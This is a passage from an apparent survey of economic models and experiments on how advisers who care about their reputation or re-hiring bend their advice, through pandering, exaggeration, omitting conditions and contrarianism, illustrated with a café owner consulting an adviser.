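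Prendergast finds that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz dispute that trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*. They show that under an optimally designed "integrity contract", the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. An employer who can write such a contract avoids Prendergast's trade-off, but a user whose only choice is to keep or drop an adviser can't offer one.

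### When the truth always comes out

Gentzkow and Shapiro's outlets report honestly once feedback is likely enough. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, assume that the evaluator always learns the truth, and they still find that full honesty is almost never possible. ("Cheap talk" is economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send.)

An adviser who wants to look competent can still be honest when there are only two options. Suppose the adviser doesn't know its own ability, but its signal is right 80 per cent of the time on average. Being right raises its reputation and being wrong lowers it, so it names the option that is more likely to be right. Its signal favours that option as long as the user's prior is between 20 and 80 per cent. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's notation, an adviser of ability *t* has a signal that is right with probability (1 + *t*)/2. If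 average ability is E*t*, honesty requires a prior between (1 − E*t*)/2 and (1 + E*t*)/2. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people report more truthfully when there is more uncertainty.

Outside that range, every adviser recommends the popular option regardless of its signal. The recommendation is sound, but the user can't tell from it what the adviser found. She therefore can't combine that evidence with a second adviser's, even though the two together might have changed her mind.

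Much advice has more possible answers than a choice between two sites. Suppose the owner expects a new café to take £100,000 a year, while the adviser's analysis gives £140,000. If her expectation and the analysis are equally reliable, the best estimate is £120,000. She will judge the adviser by how close its finding was to the actual takings. The adviser expects these to be about £120,000, so it does best to report £120,000 as its finding. The owner believes this, averages it with her own figure and plans for £110,000.

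The user can't solve the problem by correcting for it. If she learns to read "£120,000" as £140,000, the adviser will say "£110,000" so that she reads it as £120,000. She can then no longer rely on precise figures, only on coarser messages. In one equilibrium, the adviser says only whether its finding was above or below what she expected. She interprets this correctly, so the advice doesn't mislead her on average, but she doesn't learn the rest of what the adviser knows.

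Ottaviani and Sørensen argue that a finding carries information about the adviser as well as the world. Some combinations of reported finding and eventual outcome make the adviser look abler than others. The adviser therefore chooses the report with the best prospects of making it look able, which matches what it found only by coincidence. A slight temptation may not make it switch between two options, but on a continuous scale it can always shift its answer a little.

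An adviser would still report its exact finding in two special cases. In the first, the user has no prior leaning. In the second, the finding is either exactly right or pure noise, so no other figure has any chance of being exactly right.

### Advisers who know how good they are

An adviser that knows it is competent has reason to trust its own analysis more. If its analysis gives £140,000 and is four times as reliable as the owner's expectation of £100,000, the best estimate is £132,000, compared with £120,000 if the two were equally reliable. Estimates far from the user's expectation therefore tend to come from more competent advisers. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if the user expects an honest best estimate, the adviser gains by exaggerating, upward if its evidence is above her expectation and downward if it is below.

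The direction depends heavily on whether the user expects the adviser's raw finding or its best estimate. If she expects the raw finding, an adviser that knows its ability still shades its report toward her prior, though less so the more able it is. The same consultant could therefore understate a survey result and overstate the forecast based on it.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who invests in a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. The manager at first exaggerates private information, but eventually becomes too conservative and unwilling to change the investment when new information arrives. In their model, the manager makes the decision and the evaluator never sees the true state. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that because the manager bears part of the cost of a bad investment, exaggeration doesn't destroy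 communication the way it does when an adviser only talks and bears none of that cost. An observer can work out what the manager knew from the amount invested, even though exaggeration makes that amount wrong.

An adviser that knows its own ability may also contradict the user on a yes-or-no question to look competent. Suppose the café owner thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the high street is the better site. Half of all advisers are able and get signals that are right 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are mediocre and get signals that are right 70 per cent of the time. When the signal favours the station, an able adviser gives the station a 75 per cent chance of being better, and a mediocre one gives it 44 per cent. If every adviser recommended the site it thought more likely to be better, only able advisers would ever name the station. Naming it would then prove ability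 even if the station turned out to be the worse site, so mediocre advisers would start naming it too.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version of this model, mediocre advisers do so part of the time. With the numbers above, and a payoff proportional to reputation, they name the station about 91 per cent of the time when their signal points to it, although the high street is the better bet in every such case. If advisers didn't know which kind they were, they would treat their signals as 80 per cent reliable. After a station signal, the station would then have a 57 per cent chance of being right, and naming it would be honest and sensible. So the contrarian advice comes entirely from mediocre advisers who know they are mediocre.

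Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, find a similar reversal among managers, who follow the herd if they have no special knowledge of their own ability and go against it if they have enough. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, extends this to consultation. Decision makers who care about their reputations contradict both the prior and other people's recommendations too often. Some don't consult anyone even when advice is free, presumably because asking would suggest that they needed help. Even advisers who care only about the outcome may then distort their reports to offset the contradiction they expect. As *Careerist Judges* points out, Levy's model, like most work on career concerns, assumes that the market eventually learns whether the decision was right. Contrarian behaviour can therefore persist even when results become known.

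An earlier version of Levy's paper, *Strategic Consultation in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2000), obtains the same results without any competition for wages or a future job, so they don't require rivalry. But rivalry can separately push advice away from the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, find that forecasters in a winner-take-all contest spread their forecasts too widely. Caring about relative reputation isn't enough to produce this effect, since in their 2006 model it changes nothing if the advisers' signals are independent and there is no special prize for ranking first.

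Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, find that two experts with the same initial reputation can both report everything they know. An expert who starts with a better reputation than the other has more reason to make it hard to tell which of them is better.

### Avoiding the look of bias

A user may trust an adviser's ability but doubt its motives. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) studies an adviser who wants exactly what the user wants but might seem biased to the user. One of his examples is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favours better relations with Cuba and doesn't want to seem soft on communism.

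In café terms, suppose the two sites are equally likely to be better and the owner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her adviser secretly favours the station's landlord. A biased adviser always names the station. An unbiased one reports its signal, which is right 75 per cent of the time. The owner later learns which site was better. If the adviser named the high street, she knows that it is unbiased, even if the advice was wrong. If it named the station and was right, the probability that it is unbiased is

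0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

If it named the station and was wrong, the probability is 0.20. An adviser can therefore give honest advice, turn out to be right and still lose reputation, because a biased adviser would have been more likely to say the same thing. Verification reduces the loss but doesn't reverse it.

In Morris's model, even a well-meaning adviser may avoid this loss, because it wants the user to listen next time, when it may again know something useful. The user chooses how far to go in one direction, for example how much of her budget to put into the station, and her loss is the square of the distance between her choice and the ideal amount. With the numbers above, and a biased adviser that cares equally about both decisions, an unbiased adviser tells the truth unless the next decision is at least about twelve times as important as the present one. The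 damage is therefore confined to decisions that are fairly minor compared with future ones, but for an adviser with decades of work ahead, that could be most decisions.

Stronger concern for reputation can stop communication altogether. When unbiased advisers start to avoid naming the station, the owner learns less from hearing "high street", so unbiased advisers do less harm by saying it falsely and do so more often. Biased advisers also have less reason to name the station, because doing so damages their reputation more and the owner hardly believes them. If advisers care enough about the future, the owner learns nothing from either kind's advice and still can't tell the two kinds apart.

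Users can still gain from watching for signs of bias, because biased advisers may behave better when watched and users may learn which advisers to trust. Morris finds that these gains can be larger or smaller than the loss from unbiased advisers holding back.

The result depends on the user suspecting bias in a known direction. If she thought bias toward either site equally likely, an unbiased adviser could report honestly, since neither answer would look worse. With more than two possible answers, Morris expects advisers to cluster in the middle. The problem also disappears if the adviser can later prove what evidence it had, so it mainly affects expert judgement that is hard to document.

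### Leaving out the conditions

An adviser can also protect its reputation by saying less. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, compares unconditional and conditional recommendations. A doctor might recommend a treatment to everyone, or only to patients who develop certain symptoms. The conditional recommendation is more useful if the doctor is competent, but it also tests that competence.

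Suppose a café owner is deciding whether to open a second branch, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it would be a good idea. Her adviser can say "open it" or "open it if the council approves the new bus route". If the adviser is competent, the conditional advice is right 90 per cent of the time. If the adviser is incompetent, the bus route is irrelevant and the conditional advice is right half the time. Both the owner and the adviser think there is a 50 per cent chance that the adviser is competent. The conditional advice is therefore right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for "open it".

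Unconditional advice ("open it") leaves the adviser's reputation at 0.50, whatever happens. Conditional advice raises it to 0.64 if it proves right and lowers it to 0.17 if it proves wrong. If the owner keeps only advisers with a reputation of at least 0.50, an adviser who gives unconditional advice always keeps the contract, while one who gives conditional advice loses it 30 per cent of the time. The adviser therefore leaves out the condition about the bus route if the contract is worth more to it than two-thirds of the value of a correct decision (0.2 / 0.3).

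The owner can't blame the adviser for the omission, because she doesn't know which conditions mattered. Davies has in mind the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the public had little independent knowledge to check official advice against. The assumption that the listener lacks such knowledge is weaker for a café owner who already knows that footfall depends on buses. The adviser also knows the condition and withholds it, which is different from refusing to admit ignorance.

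An adviser has reason to omit the condition only if a fall in reputation would hurt it more than a comparable rise would help. If the rise would help more, the adviser includes the condition because the test is worth the risk. A user can change which of these applies through her rule for retaining the adviser. In this example, if she set the cut-off slightly above 0.50, the adviser would always lose the contract by giving unconditional advice and would keep it only by giving a correct conditional recommendation. Davies also notes that an adviser certain to pass the cut-off, or certain to fail it, has no reputational reason to simplify.

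### When the user can reject every option

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes a distortion that doesn't involve reputation. The adviser agrees with the user about which project is best, but gets nothing if she rejects them all. A consultant who will be paid to fit out a café, wherever it is, is in roughly this position, because the owner may decide not to open one. The consultant has to persuade her to go ahead as well as tell her where.

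Suppose the high street is worth either 4 or 6 and the station either 1 or 7, with all four combinations equally likely, and only the adviser knows the actual values. The high street is the popular option because it is worth 5 on average and the station is worth 4. An honest adviser recommends the station only when it is worth 7, and recommends the high street whenever the station is worth 1. The owner can't tell from a high street recommendation whether the high street is worth 4 or 6, so its expected value is still 5. The station is *conditionally better-looking*, meaning that its expected value when an honest adviser recommends it is higher than the high street's when the adviser recommends the high street.

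If the owner's payoff from not opening a café is below 5, she accepts either recommendation and the adviser is honest. If it is 5.2, she would accept an honest recommendation of the station but reject an honest recommendation of the high street. An adviser who knows that the station is worth 1 and the high street 4 would then prefer to recommend the station, because a poor café is better for the adviser than none.

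In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues find, when the high street is worth 4 and the station 1, the adviser recommends the station one-third of the time. This makes a recommended high street less likely to be worth only 4 and raises its expected value to exactly 5.2. The owner accepts a recommendation of the high street one time in four and always accepts the station. An adviser with a high street worth 4 therefore expects a payoff of 1 from either recommendation and is willing to make either one. When it recommends the station, both sides get 1, although both would have preferred the high street.

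Here the adviser panders away from the popular option, because a recommendation raises the owner's opinion of the station more. The adviser would pander toward the popular option if it also looked better once recommended. The owner can even be worse off when not opening is worth more to her. Her average payoff is 6 when not opening is worth less than 5, but falls to 5.75 when it is worth 5.2. If it is worth more than 5.5, she rejects every recommendation.

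Committing to a rule in advance reduces the pandering but, under fairly mild conditions, doesn't eliminate it. Che and colleagues also find that when pandering occurs, the user would do better to let the adviser decide than to hear the advice and decide herself. In this example, handing over the choice would restore her average payoff of 6. But she would give up her right to reject a café, even when the best site was worth only 4.

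### Assumptions and directions

| Model | Assumption that fixes the direction | Direction of the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | The user has a favourite answer and may not learn the truth | Toward her prior |
| Prendergast | The evaluator compares the report with her own private information | Toward what the adviser thinks she found |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen, ability unknown | The user expects raw findings and later learns the truth | Toward her prior |
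| Ottaviani and Sørensen, ability known | The user expects best estimates, and abler advisers have more extreme ones | Away from her prior |
| Prendergast and Stole | The manager wants to look like a fast learner and makes the decision | Exaggeration first, excessive caution later |
| Levy | Decision makers know their own ability | Against the prior and other people's advice |
| Morris | The user suspects bias in a known direction | Away from what a biased adviser would say |
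| Davies | A fall in reputation costs more than a rise gains, and the user can't spot omissions | Toward advice without conditions |
| Che and colleagues | The user may reject every option | Toward the conditionally better-looking option |

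## What changes when the adviser is evaluated many times?

Most of the models so far give the adviser only one or two chances to impress. A longer record should help, because luck evens out and the user can eventually see who tends to be right. In Holmström's model, however, managers work hardest while their talent is still unknown, and he warned that "time need not always be a blessing". Much depends on how quickly the user can learn from the record and on what the adviser does in the meantime.

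### How quickly a record informs

Suppose the café owner now runs a chain and asks her adviser a yes-or-no question every week. She wants to know whether it is right 70 per cent of the time or only 60 per cent, and she starts with even odds. By Bayes' rule, each verified success multiplies the odds in favour of 70 per cent by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. Each verified mistake multiplies them by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, so one mistake cancels nearly two successes.

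It is easier to take logarithms, so that the effects of successive outcomes add up. If the adviser really is right 70 per cent of the time, each verified outcome adds on average

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.1079 − 0.0863 = 0.0216

to the log of the odds. (The unit is the nat, which measures information in natural logarithms.) To be 95 per cent sure she needs odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 is about 2.944. On average that takes about

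2.944 / 0.0216 ≈ 136

verified outcomes. If she learns the right answer to only one question in five, and draws no conclusion from the others, she needs about 680 consultations, or thirteen years of weekly questions.

After a year, with about ten verified outcomes, the weaker adviser has a 40 per cent chance of having done at least as well as the stronger one. Even after 136 outcomes, there is roughly a one in ten chance that judging by the record will give the wrong answer. Bigger differences show up sooner. It takes about 13 outcomes to tell an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time from one who is right 60 per cent of the time, and nine successes in a row are enough to tell an adviser who is never wrong from one who is right 70 per cent of the time.

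All this assumes that the adviser reports honestly. If it always recommends the popular option, its record shows only how often that option is right, not how good the adviser's own evidence is. Pandering therefore slows down the learning through which users might have detected it.

### When honesty returns

A long future can still change what the adviser wants to say now. *Will truth out?* (Klein and Mylovanov, 2017) studies an adviser that wants to appear competent and is tempted to shade its reports toward the common prior. Klein and Mylovanov show that a long horizon creates an opposing incentive, which outweighs this temptation if the adviser is patient enough, the horizon is long enough given that patience, and a competent adviser's evidence is good enough given both.

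*Should the Flatterers be Avoided?* (2011), an earlier draft, assumes that the adviser cares only about staying employed and that neither the adviser nor the owner knows at first whether the adviser is competent. To see how the long-run incentive can work under these assumptions, suppose the owner thinks the popular answer to each question has an 80 per cent chance of being right. Half of all advisers are competent and never wrong, while the others have worthless evidence that is right half the time. The right answer always becomes known, and the owner dismisses an adviser at its first mistake, since a mistake proves incompetence.

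Suppose now that the adviser's first analysis contradicts the popular answer. After allowing for the chance that the adviser is incompetent, the popular answer still has a 4/7 chance of being right, so an adviser that considers only the next renewal gives that answer. But if the popular answer proves right, the adviser learns that its own analysis was wrong and that it is therefore incompetent. From then on, it does best by giving popular answers, which pass each check 80 per cent of the time. It can then expect at most five more consultations on average, however long the owner stays in business.

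If the adviser had reported its analysis, it would have kept the job with probability 3/7. If it kept the job, there would be a two-thirds chance that it was competent, and a competent adviser that reports what it finds is never dismissed. If only three more consultations are possible, the panderer can expect 1.4 of them and the honest adviser 1.1. The honest adviser can expect more than the panderer when seven or more are possible, and with twenty it can expect 6.0 compared with the panderer's 2.8.

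In this example, pandering saves the adviser's job only when its evidence was wrong, which is when the job is least worth saving. Because the gain from honesty comes late, an adviser that values each consultation at three-quarters of the one before will pander at first, even if the relationship could last for ever. If competent advisers often make mistakes, a wrong analysis is weak evidence of incompetence, and pandering will sometimes save the job of an adviser with a good future. In the 70 against 60 per cent case, where hundreds of consultations may pass before anyone can tell the two apart, there is little reason to expect repeated evaluation to discourage pandering much.

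When the horizon is shorter, the best equilibrium in the 2011 draft includes a grace period, during which the adviser gathers private information about its own quality. The example shows how this can help. One success raises the adviser's confidence in its competence from 50 to 67 per cent. Above 60 per cent, its analysis is a better guide than the popular answer, so it has reason to report what it finds even if it considers only the next check.

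### The honest mechanic

Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) models an adviser whose concern for future business discourages honesty. The adviser is a car mechanic who serves a series of motorists, each only once. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants exactly what the motorist wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists can see which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not whether the cars needed them. The good mechanic faces a suspicion similar to the one Morris's honest adviser faced, but over an endless series of customers rather than two decisions.

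Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one is worth -2, and staying away is worth 0. The chance that the mechanic is bad starts at 1 per cent. If a good mechanic always does the right repair, half of its jobs are engine replacements, so each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. A motorist stays away once the probability that the mechanic is bad exceeds two-thirds, which happens if the first eight jobs are all engine replacements.

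Suppose a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and the eighth customer also needs a new engine. Replacing it earns 1 today and nothing afterwards, because nobody will come again. A tune-up is the wrong repair and costs 2, but it proves that the mechanic is good, because a bad mechanic would never do one. If motorists always hire a mechanic who is known to be good, and the mechanic values each period at 90 per cent of the one before, the future business is worth 9, so the mechanic does the tune-up.

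The eighth motorist can work this out. She knows that a good mechanic will give her a tune-up and a bad one will replace her engine, whatever her car needs. Either way she expects to lose 0.5, so she stays away. Seven engine replacements are therefore enough to end the business, which puts the mechanic in the same position after six, and then after five. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first customer, so a one-in-a-hundred chance that the mechanic is bad is enough to keep every motorist away.

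*Lecture 10* of an MIT game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024) calculates how patient a good mechanic must be before it acts against the customer's interest. If the right repair is worth *u* and the wrong one costs *w*, this happens when the mechanic's discount factor is above (*u* + *w*)/(2*u* + *w*), which is 0.75 with these numbers. A mechanic who expected no future business would do the right repair, and motorists would come. The complete collapse depends on the assumption that a mechanic who has proved to be good is always hired. Without that assumption, some motorists come in some equilibria, but the value of the business to the mechanic and the customers still shrinks towards zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

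Patience restores honesty in Klein and Mylovanov's model but eliminates it in Ely and Välimäki's. In the mechanic's case, the honest answer looks bad, and customers who stay away learn nothing that could change their minds. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, find that these two properties matter most: users can decline to take part, and anything an adviser could do to attract them might be mistaken for a sign of a bad type. They mention doctors and stockbrokers as other possible cases.

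Ely and colleagues show that feedback doesn't solve the mechanic's problem unless it is perfectly accurate, because an honest engine replacement can still look like an unnecessary one. A large enough chance that the mechanic is incorruptible, and does the right repair whatever the effect on its reputation, can help. With the numbers above, motorists always come if that chance is above one-third. A small chance helps little, even if bad mechanics are rarer still, because an ordinary good mechanic is still tempted to do the needless tune-up.

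Shortening customers' memory doesn't help much. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* considers motorists who see only the most recent periods. If they can see far back, reputation is still bad, because a run of suspicious repairs keeps customers away, and their absence keeps others away too. The market survives if they see only a short way back, but only because they learn too little to change any decision. No length of memory in between lets them learn something useful without tempting the mechanic.

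One-off customers are part of the problem because none of them will accept a loss today so that later motorists can learn who is honest. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives, as a café owner who keeps consulting the same adviser does. But Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, find a related breakdown with a single long-lived user.

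Deb and colleagues give the example of a news website that wants its reader to keep visiting. A good site sometimes has a solid story and sometimes a shaky one that may turn out to be false. A bad site has neither, though it can always publish something untrue. A story that proves true shows that the site is good. A false story harms the reader but not the site, so a good site publishes shaky ones to prove itself. Some readers will tolerate this. Others need the site to hold back at least some of the time, but Deb and colleagues show that such a reader can't get it to do this by rewarding restraint with future visits. As a result, she never visits, even if she is almost certain that the site is good, and no matter how patient the site is.

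They find that, oddly, the relationship can still work if both sides expect it to end once the site has proved its quality, because the site then gains nothing by rushing to prove it.

### Caution at the top

A good record also changes what the adviser has to lose. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model of reputational conservatism, where safe advice leaves an expert's reputation unchanged, risky advice raises it after a success and lowers it after a failure. Let *G* be the value to the expert of the rise and *L* the cost of the fall. An expert who cares only about reputation recommends the risk when the chance of success is at least

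*L* / (*G* + *L*).

The central result is that this threshold rises with reputation if failure also becomes more damaging relative to the benefit of success. For example, suppose that a competent expert's risky recommendations succeed 80 per cent of the time and a weak expert's 50 per cent, that these rates are fixed, and that the expert's payoff is proportional to reputation.

| Reputation before | After a success | After a failure | Chance of success needed |
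|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 53% |
| 50% | 61.5% | 28.6% | 65% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 78.3% | 77% |

The last column shows the success rate that users expect at each level of reputation (for example, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65). Users hold a trusted expert to a higher standard, and a project that only just meets it offers the expert no expected gain. On this account, senior experts will propose fewer risky projects than juniors, and those they do propose will succeed more often.

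Lukyanov and Vlasova also suggest that trusted experts are more cautious because users act on their advice more often, which makes failures more visible. In their model, though, the greater chance that users follow the advice multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so it doesn't affect the threshold. The result depends entirely on the condition about successes and failures. Lukyanov and Vlasova give examples in which that condition fails and the relation between reputation and risk can reverse.

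In the repeated model in Lukyanov and Vlasova's *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (2025), clients put more effort into carrying out advice from an expert they trust. Failure might therefore hurt a trusted expert more, because it is harder to blame on poor execution. Suppose that 90 per cent of the projects a competent expert recommends are sound, compared with 60 per cent for a weak expert, and that a sound project succeeds with a probability equal to the client's effort. An expert with a reputation of 50 per cent rises to 60 per cent after a success, however hard the client worked. After a failure, the expert's reputation falls to 44 per cent if the client's effort was 0.5, but to 29 per cent if it was 0.9. Greater patience makes the expert even more cautious.

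*Endogenous Vindication*, the 2026 revision, rebuilds this model and weakens the general claim. The expert can now release or withhold a favourable certificate, which the project needs to go ahead. The expert cares about the client's gain as well as future income, and dislikes uncertainty about that income. Advice no longer has to follow a single threshold in reputation. In one of the paper's examples, a success moves the expert into a range of reputation where it withholds further certificates. When reputation is almost certain, however, the expert releases every favourable certificate.

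This is less of a contradiction than it seems. In the table, the loss from a failure grows relative to the gain from a success as reputation rises, but both are smaller at 90 per cent than at 50, and both approach zero as reputation approaches 100 per cent. At a reputation of 99 per cent, a success adds about 0.4 points and a failure takes away about 1.5. That is enough to make an expert cautious if it cares only about its reputation, but even a modest concern for the client can outweigh it. Caution is therefore most plausible for experts who have a strong reputation that could still be damaged and little stake in how the client does.

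In the revised model, cutting the fixed cost of starting a project also never reduces the amount of advice, but making effort easier for the client sometimes does. The client then works harder, so failure reveals more, and the expert may prefer to stay silent. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that this can happen for some values of the model's parameters, not that it is typical.

### Dismissing the competent

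So far the adviser has had a reputation to protect. In *Too good to be truthful*, Schottmüller (2016) examines an adviser who becomes so well regarded that the threat of dismissal for incompetence no longer matters.

For each question, one of several options fits the user's needs and one, usually a different one, pays the adviser a bonus. The user has no favourite for the adviser to pander to. She follows the advice, sees whether the option fitted her needs, and decides whether to keep using the adviser. An incompetent adviser knows nothing useful and always recommends the bonus option. A competent one has good evidence, but gives up a bonus now only if doing so protects later bonuses.

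In Schottmüller's numerical example there are three options, and a competent adviser's first choice is right 90 per cent of the time. The user dismisses the adviser if she puts the chance that it is competent below 35 per cent. Between 35 and 75 per cent she keeps it, and a competent adviser always recommends the option most likely to suit her, because one bad recommendation can get it dismissed. For example, if she puts the chance at 60 per cent and expects the adviser's best advice, a bad recommendation lowers her estimate to 18 per cent, and she dismisses it.

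If she is 90 per cent sure that the adviser is competent, the same mistake would lower her belief only to 57 per cent. If she always forgave it, the adviser could collect its bonus and blame bad luck. She therefore has to dismiss even a highly regarded adviser some of the time after a bad recommendation, though she still thinks it is probably competent. For this threat to be credible, advice at this level of belief must be poor enough that she is indifferent between leaving and staying. As her belief approaches certainty, the adviser's recommendations suit her only about 34 per cent of the time, hardly better than picking one of the three options at random.

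The user thus gets the best advice when she is unsure about the adviser. In this example, even a competent adviser lasts fewer than seven consultations on average, whatever she believed at the start. The adviser also loses. If it could commit to always giving its best advice, it would expect more bonuses in total, because it would keep its job and its best advice would be the bonus option a third of the time. But its evidence is private, so nobody could check that it was keeping the commitment.

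Schottmüller's real-world example is Jack Grubman, a telecoms analyst whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission banned from the industry for life in 2003. The allegations against him concerned conflicts of interest, not lack of skill. When a company hired him as a consultant a year later, its share price rose, which suggests that investors still believed he was competent. One case can't show how often this happens, and the model requires a conflict of interest that an adviser who depends only on approval may not have. The model's limit on how long the relationship lasts also loosens as the adviser becomes more patient.

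### The latest outcome or the whole record

Users often judge an adviser by the latest outcome. In *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard*, Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) use a model of politicians and voters to show that this kind of judgment can reduce effort. In each term, the politician learns privately whether conditions are good or bad. Failure is certain in bad conditions, while in good ones the result depends on effort. A voter who sees a failure can't tell whether bad conditions or low effort caused it.

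Suppose the café chain's adviser earns a fee of 1 each period and full effort would cost it 1. Half of the owner's questions are hopeless whatever the adviser does, and the adviser can tell which. It values a payoff in the next period at 60 per cent of the same payoff in this one.

If the owner dismisses the adviser after any failure, the job is worth 1 to the adviser, after accounting for fees, effort and the risk of an undeserved dismissal. Keeping the job for next time is then worth 0.6 today, so the adviser will put in at most 60 per cent of full effort. The owner can't get more by being stricter, because she is already using her only punishment, but she can make success worth more.

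Suppose the owner lets a success protect the adviser from dismissal for its next failure, but doesn't let it build up protection against several failures. A protected job is now worth 1.6 and an unprotected one still 1. An unprotected adviser works to earn the protected job, so it puts in 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 of full effort. A protected adviser risks losing only the difference in value between the two jobs, so it puts in 0.6 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.36. Each situation arises half the time in the long run, so forgiving some failures raises average effort from 0.60 to 0.66.

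Under the best rule that Acharya and colleagues find, a new politician is removed after one failure. Each success improves the politician's standing and each failure reduces it, and effort tends to fall as the job becomes more secure. After enough successes in a row, the politician can never be removed and stops working altogether. Voters accept this because the prospect of security made the politician work harder earlier. If voters can't be trusted to keep this bargain, the pattern is much the same, except that no politician becomes completely secure.

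Looking only at the latest result is good enough when the burden of effort is small or the future matters a great deal. With the numbers above, this simple rule would produce full effort if the burden of full effort were no more than 0.6. An earlier draft, *Optimal Political Career Dynamics* (2021), reaches the same conclusion about patient politicians.

The model is about diligence, and it assumes the voter always sees the result. If the café owner sees only the recommendation, an insecure adviser may put its effort into guessing what she wants to hear. The case for keeping new advisers insecure is therefore strongest where she can check what they tell her. It is weaker when good advisers are rare. In an extension of the model where some politicians are incapable of success, voters replace one after another until they find a capable one. Dismissing a capable politician after a failure could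 mean another long search, so voters have more to lose by carrying out the threat that makes the politician work.

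## Do human advisers who can be dismissed bend their advice?

Pandering is hard to detect outside the laboratory because the adviser's evidence is usually hidden. Experimenters can avoid this problem by supplying the evidence.

### Advice about coloured balls

Meloso and colleagues did this at Bocconi University in Milan, with 94 participants who played either advisers or users. Each round began with a ball that had a coloured shell, which was the adviser's signal, and a hidden core, which was the truth. The ball came from one of two equally likely urns, which represented the adviser's competence. In the good urn, shell and core always matched, while in the bad urn the shell gave no clue to the core. Neither player knew which urn the ball came from.

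The adviser reported the colour of the shell. The user then saw the core and estimated the probability that the urn was good. She earned more for an accurate estimate, and the adviser earned more for a high one. Blue was the popular answer, because six cores in ten were blue in one version of the game and eight in ten in the other. Advisers had to report blue shells truthfully, so they could misreport only by calling an orange shell blue. They decided before each draw whether to do so.

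When six cores in ten are blue, an orange shell means the core is orange with probability 2/3. If the adviser reports "orange", the user should raise her estimate to 2/3 when the core is orange and drop it to 0 when it is blue, so an honest adviser can expect an estimate of 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.44. If she trusts advisers, honesty is the better choice, because a false "blue" raises her estimate to 2/3 only when the core happens to be blue, for an expected 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.22. But if she thinks advisers say "blue" whatever they see, she learns nothing from the report and leaves her estimate at 0.5, which is more than the honest adviser can expect. In this version, honesty is better only if she believes advisers are truthful more than four times in seven.

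When eight cores in ten are blue, the core is probably blue even if the shell is orange, and misreporting benefits the adviser whatever the user believes. An adviser who sees an orange shell and reports "blue" hides a finding but still names the more likely answer. A false "blue" goes against the balance of the evidence, as pandering does, only in the version where six cores in ten are blue.

Experienced advisers planned to tell the truth 49 per cent of the time in the six-in-ten version and 37 per cent in the eight-in-ten version. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction that theory predicts. More surprisingly, advisers in the six-in-ten version chose to misreport about half the time even though, given how users actually behaved, honesty led to slightly higher estimates of their competence, by 2.4 percentage points. In the eight-in-ten version, misreporting led to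 estimates 10.4 points higher.

These averages combine advisers who behaved differently. About 41 per cent misreported most of the time in both versions, and 15 per cent changed their behaviour as the theory predicts. Another 30 per cent were mostly honest in both, perhaps because they disliked lying, even though honesty cost them money in one version. Meloso and colleagues stressed this costly honesty in an earlier abstract, but the later version puts more weight on how common misreporting was.

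The users did less well at allowing for it. The justified estimates in this table are what a user would estimate if they knew how often advisers misreported.

| What the user saw | Average estimate, six in ten | Justified estimate, six in ten | Average estimate, eight in ten | Justified estimate, eight in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue", correct | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| "Blue", wrong | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
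| "Orange", correct | 59% | 67% | 59% | 67% |
| "Orange", wrong | 15% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

The largest error on "blue" reports is in the second row. When many advisers say "blue" after seeing orange, a wrong "blue" may well come from an adviser whose evidence was right, so it should count less against the adviser's competence. Users instead marked it down more heavily in the version where misreporting was more common. Their estimates imply that they thought advisers were more honest in that version, when they were actually less honest. Meloso and colleagues show that users would make this mistake if they took accurate reports for honest ones. The mistake discouraged misreporting, because users penalized a wrong "blue" more than they should have, but not enough to make honesty the better strategy for advisers.

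A further experiment replaced the users with software to test how far distrust was responsible. When 47 new participants advised a program that treated every report as true, the share of truthful plans in the six-in-ten version rose from 49 to 66 per cent. It hardly changed in the eight-in-ten version, where trust shouldn't matter. Another 48 participants advised a program that started with no firm assumption about advisers' honesty and updated it from experience. They behaved just as advisers had with human users. Many misreported in the early rounds, which gave the program little basis for relying on their reports, so they had little reason to become more honest.

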